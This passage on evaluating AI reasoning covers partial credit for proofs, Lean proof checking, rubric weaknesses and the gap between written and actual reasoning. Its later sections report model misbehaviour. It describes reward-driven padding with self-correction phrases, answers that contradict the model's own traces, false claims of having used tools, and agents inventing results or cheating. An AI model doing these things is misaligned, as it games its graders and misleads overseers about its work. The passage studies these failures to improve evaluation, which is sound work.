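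Mahdavi and colleagues also explain why partial credit is hard to assign when a proof takes a new approach. To judge how far an unfinished proof has got, a grader has to know whether its approach can work and how much is left to do, and knowing a different solution isn't enough. Complete proofs are easier to grade because the grader only has to check that each step follows. A grader can therefore give full marks to any complete, valid solution and use the marking scheme only for the rest. But this rule relies on the grader's own ability to detect errors, and the marking scheme was meant to make up for weaknesses in that ability.

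Evaluators still rely on people to grade research-level work. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought in thirty experts for two days in October to mark anonymous solutions to ten problems. They judged correctness, exposition and the citation of earlier work. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and a system built on it solved nine. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. An expert can follow a proof that resembles no known solution, but assigning three reviewers to every problem is impractical for most benchmarks.

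### Formal proof checking

A formal proof avoids most of these difficulties. In a language such as Lean, the theorem and its proof are both written as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The program accepts any valid proof and rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing it looks, so it gives an exact check of the reasoning itself. PutnamBench, one of the benchmarks that Ma and colleagues mention, restates Putnam competition problems in this form, so a program can decide whether a model has proved them.

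A proof checker is exact only about the formal version of a proof. If a model writes its proof in ordinary language, someone has to translate it first, and Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation as brittle and extremely difficult. If the theorem is mistranslated, the checker can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Mahdavi and colleagues add that there is little formal mathematics to build on and that people find it hard to read. A checker also doesn't determine how much credit an unfinished proof deserves.

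Outside mathematics, the main obstacle is deciding which premises to allow. Suppose someone translated Response B to the ramp question into the claim that if v² = gh, the deceleration a is μg/2, and d = v²/2a, then d = h/μ. Lean would accept a proof of this because the conclusion follows from the assumptions. B's errors are in the first two assumptions, which are physically false. To catch these errors, an expert would have to specify which laws of mechanics a solution may assume and how they apply to the block. That is feasible for a ramp, but much of the reasoning about a patient's treatment or a company's legal risk consists of deciding which facts matter and how much to trust them, which can't be settled by a set of axioms.

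### Credit for reciting steps

A response can also earn key points by stating the right things without using them. Someone who has memorised v² = 2gh and μmg could write both down, guess the distance, and still satisfy K1 and K2. The plasma question in FrontierScience has a similar weakness. Its rubric gives one point out of ten for considering only the first two harmonics (the first two terms of an infinite sum), but the question already states that only these two are needed.

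The problem is worse in long scientific texts. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests agents on open research problems and compares the judge's verdicts with those of experts. In one paper, an agent compared its new method with several existing ones. The judge gave credit for including the comparisons, but the expert objected that they didn't explain why the method took the form it did. Using the same rubrics, the judge had matched all 41 expert verdicts on whether a paper did what the task required, so the rubrics were much better for detecting the required content than for judging the argument that connected it.

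Rubrics can also reward the appearance of careful thought. Xie and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that trains a model on a single rubric score for the whole response. After training with the earlier method, Qwen3-8B used an average of 25.4 self-correction phrases per response on AIME 2025, up from 0.9. Many responses kept repeating the same steps, and these were right 24% of the time, compared with 53% for the others. Xie and colleagues' method instead attaches each criterion to the step it concerns, which reduced the average to 14.8 phrases and raised the share of problems with a right answer and no wrong step from 34.5% to 46.7%. The improvement was measured on a single attempt at each of about 30 problems, so its size is uncertain.

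Rubric writers can reward recitation less by giving no credit for stating a theorem without applying it, as the olympiad schemes do, and by putting more weight on links such as K3. They can also use new problems, so that a model can't repeat a solution it has seen. The three models in Ma and colleagues' test all did worse on problems published after their training data ended, possibly because they had memorised some of the older solutions. These measures work best in mathematics and physics, where a judge can test whether a link is valid. In *Into the Unknown*, the link was how well one part of a paper explained another, and the judge did not detect that it was missing.

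### Written and actual reasoning

The most basic objection is that a rubric grades only what the model writes, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. Many current models produce a long reasoning trace and then a shorter response, and the two can disagree. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, compares them for a range of that year's leading models. Every model the team investigated gave, to some degree, answers that differed from the conclusion of its own trace. Traces also commonly expressed clear doubt when the responses sounded certain. Some models claimed to have used web search or other tools they had no access to.

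Reading the trace doesn't fully solve the problem, because the trace is also written text. Ye and colleagues review earlier experiments that show this. In one, models' explanations left out features of the prompt that had biased their answers. In another, models didn't reliably use the steps they had written when they produced the final answer.

How much this objection matters depends on what the score is for. A student reading an explanation of the ramp question needs it to be correct, however the model found it. The same is true of a proof, and in both cases the rubric grades the text the reader will use. The objection is much stronger when an evaluator uses the score to predict whether the model will reason well on other questions, because the model could have recalled the answer and then written a plausible derivation to fit it. Exact match has the same weakness and provides even less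 evidence, because it ignores the derivation.

Evaluators can examine more than the final text when they grade agents. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on complete physics research projects. Programs check the results, and a second agent judges the first agent's actions, code and output files as well as its paper, because the paper alone may not reveal invented results or an attempt to cheat. This inspection can show that an agent never ran the calculation it reports, but not why it chose one formula over another.

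Another way to test the reasoning is to ask about the steps. Wang and colleagues note that the physics benchmark CritPt has checkpoints with answers that a program can verify. On the ramp question, the evaluator could ask for the speed at the bottom as well as the distance. With g = 9.8 m/s², the correct speed is 9.9 m/s, but Response B's formula gives 7.0 m/s. Exact match would therefore catch the error that it misses when it checks only the distance. This requires no judgement about the written explanation, and a response that solves the problem by another route can still supply the number. But the solver can learn from the extra question that the speed may be useful, and this method works only for steps that have a definite value.
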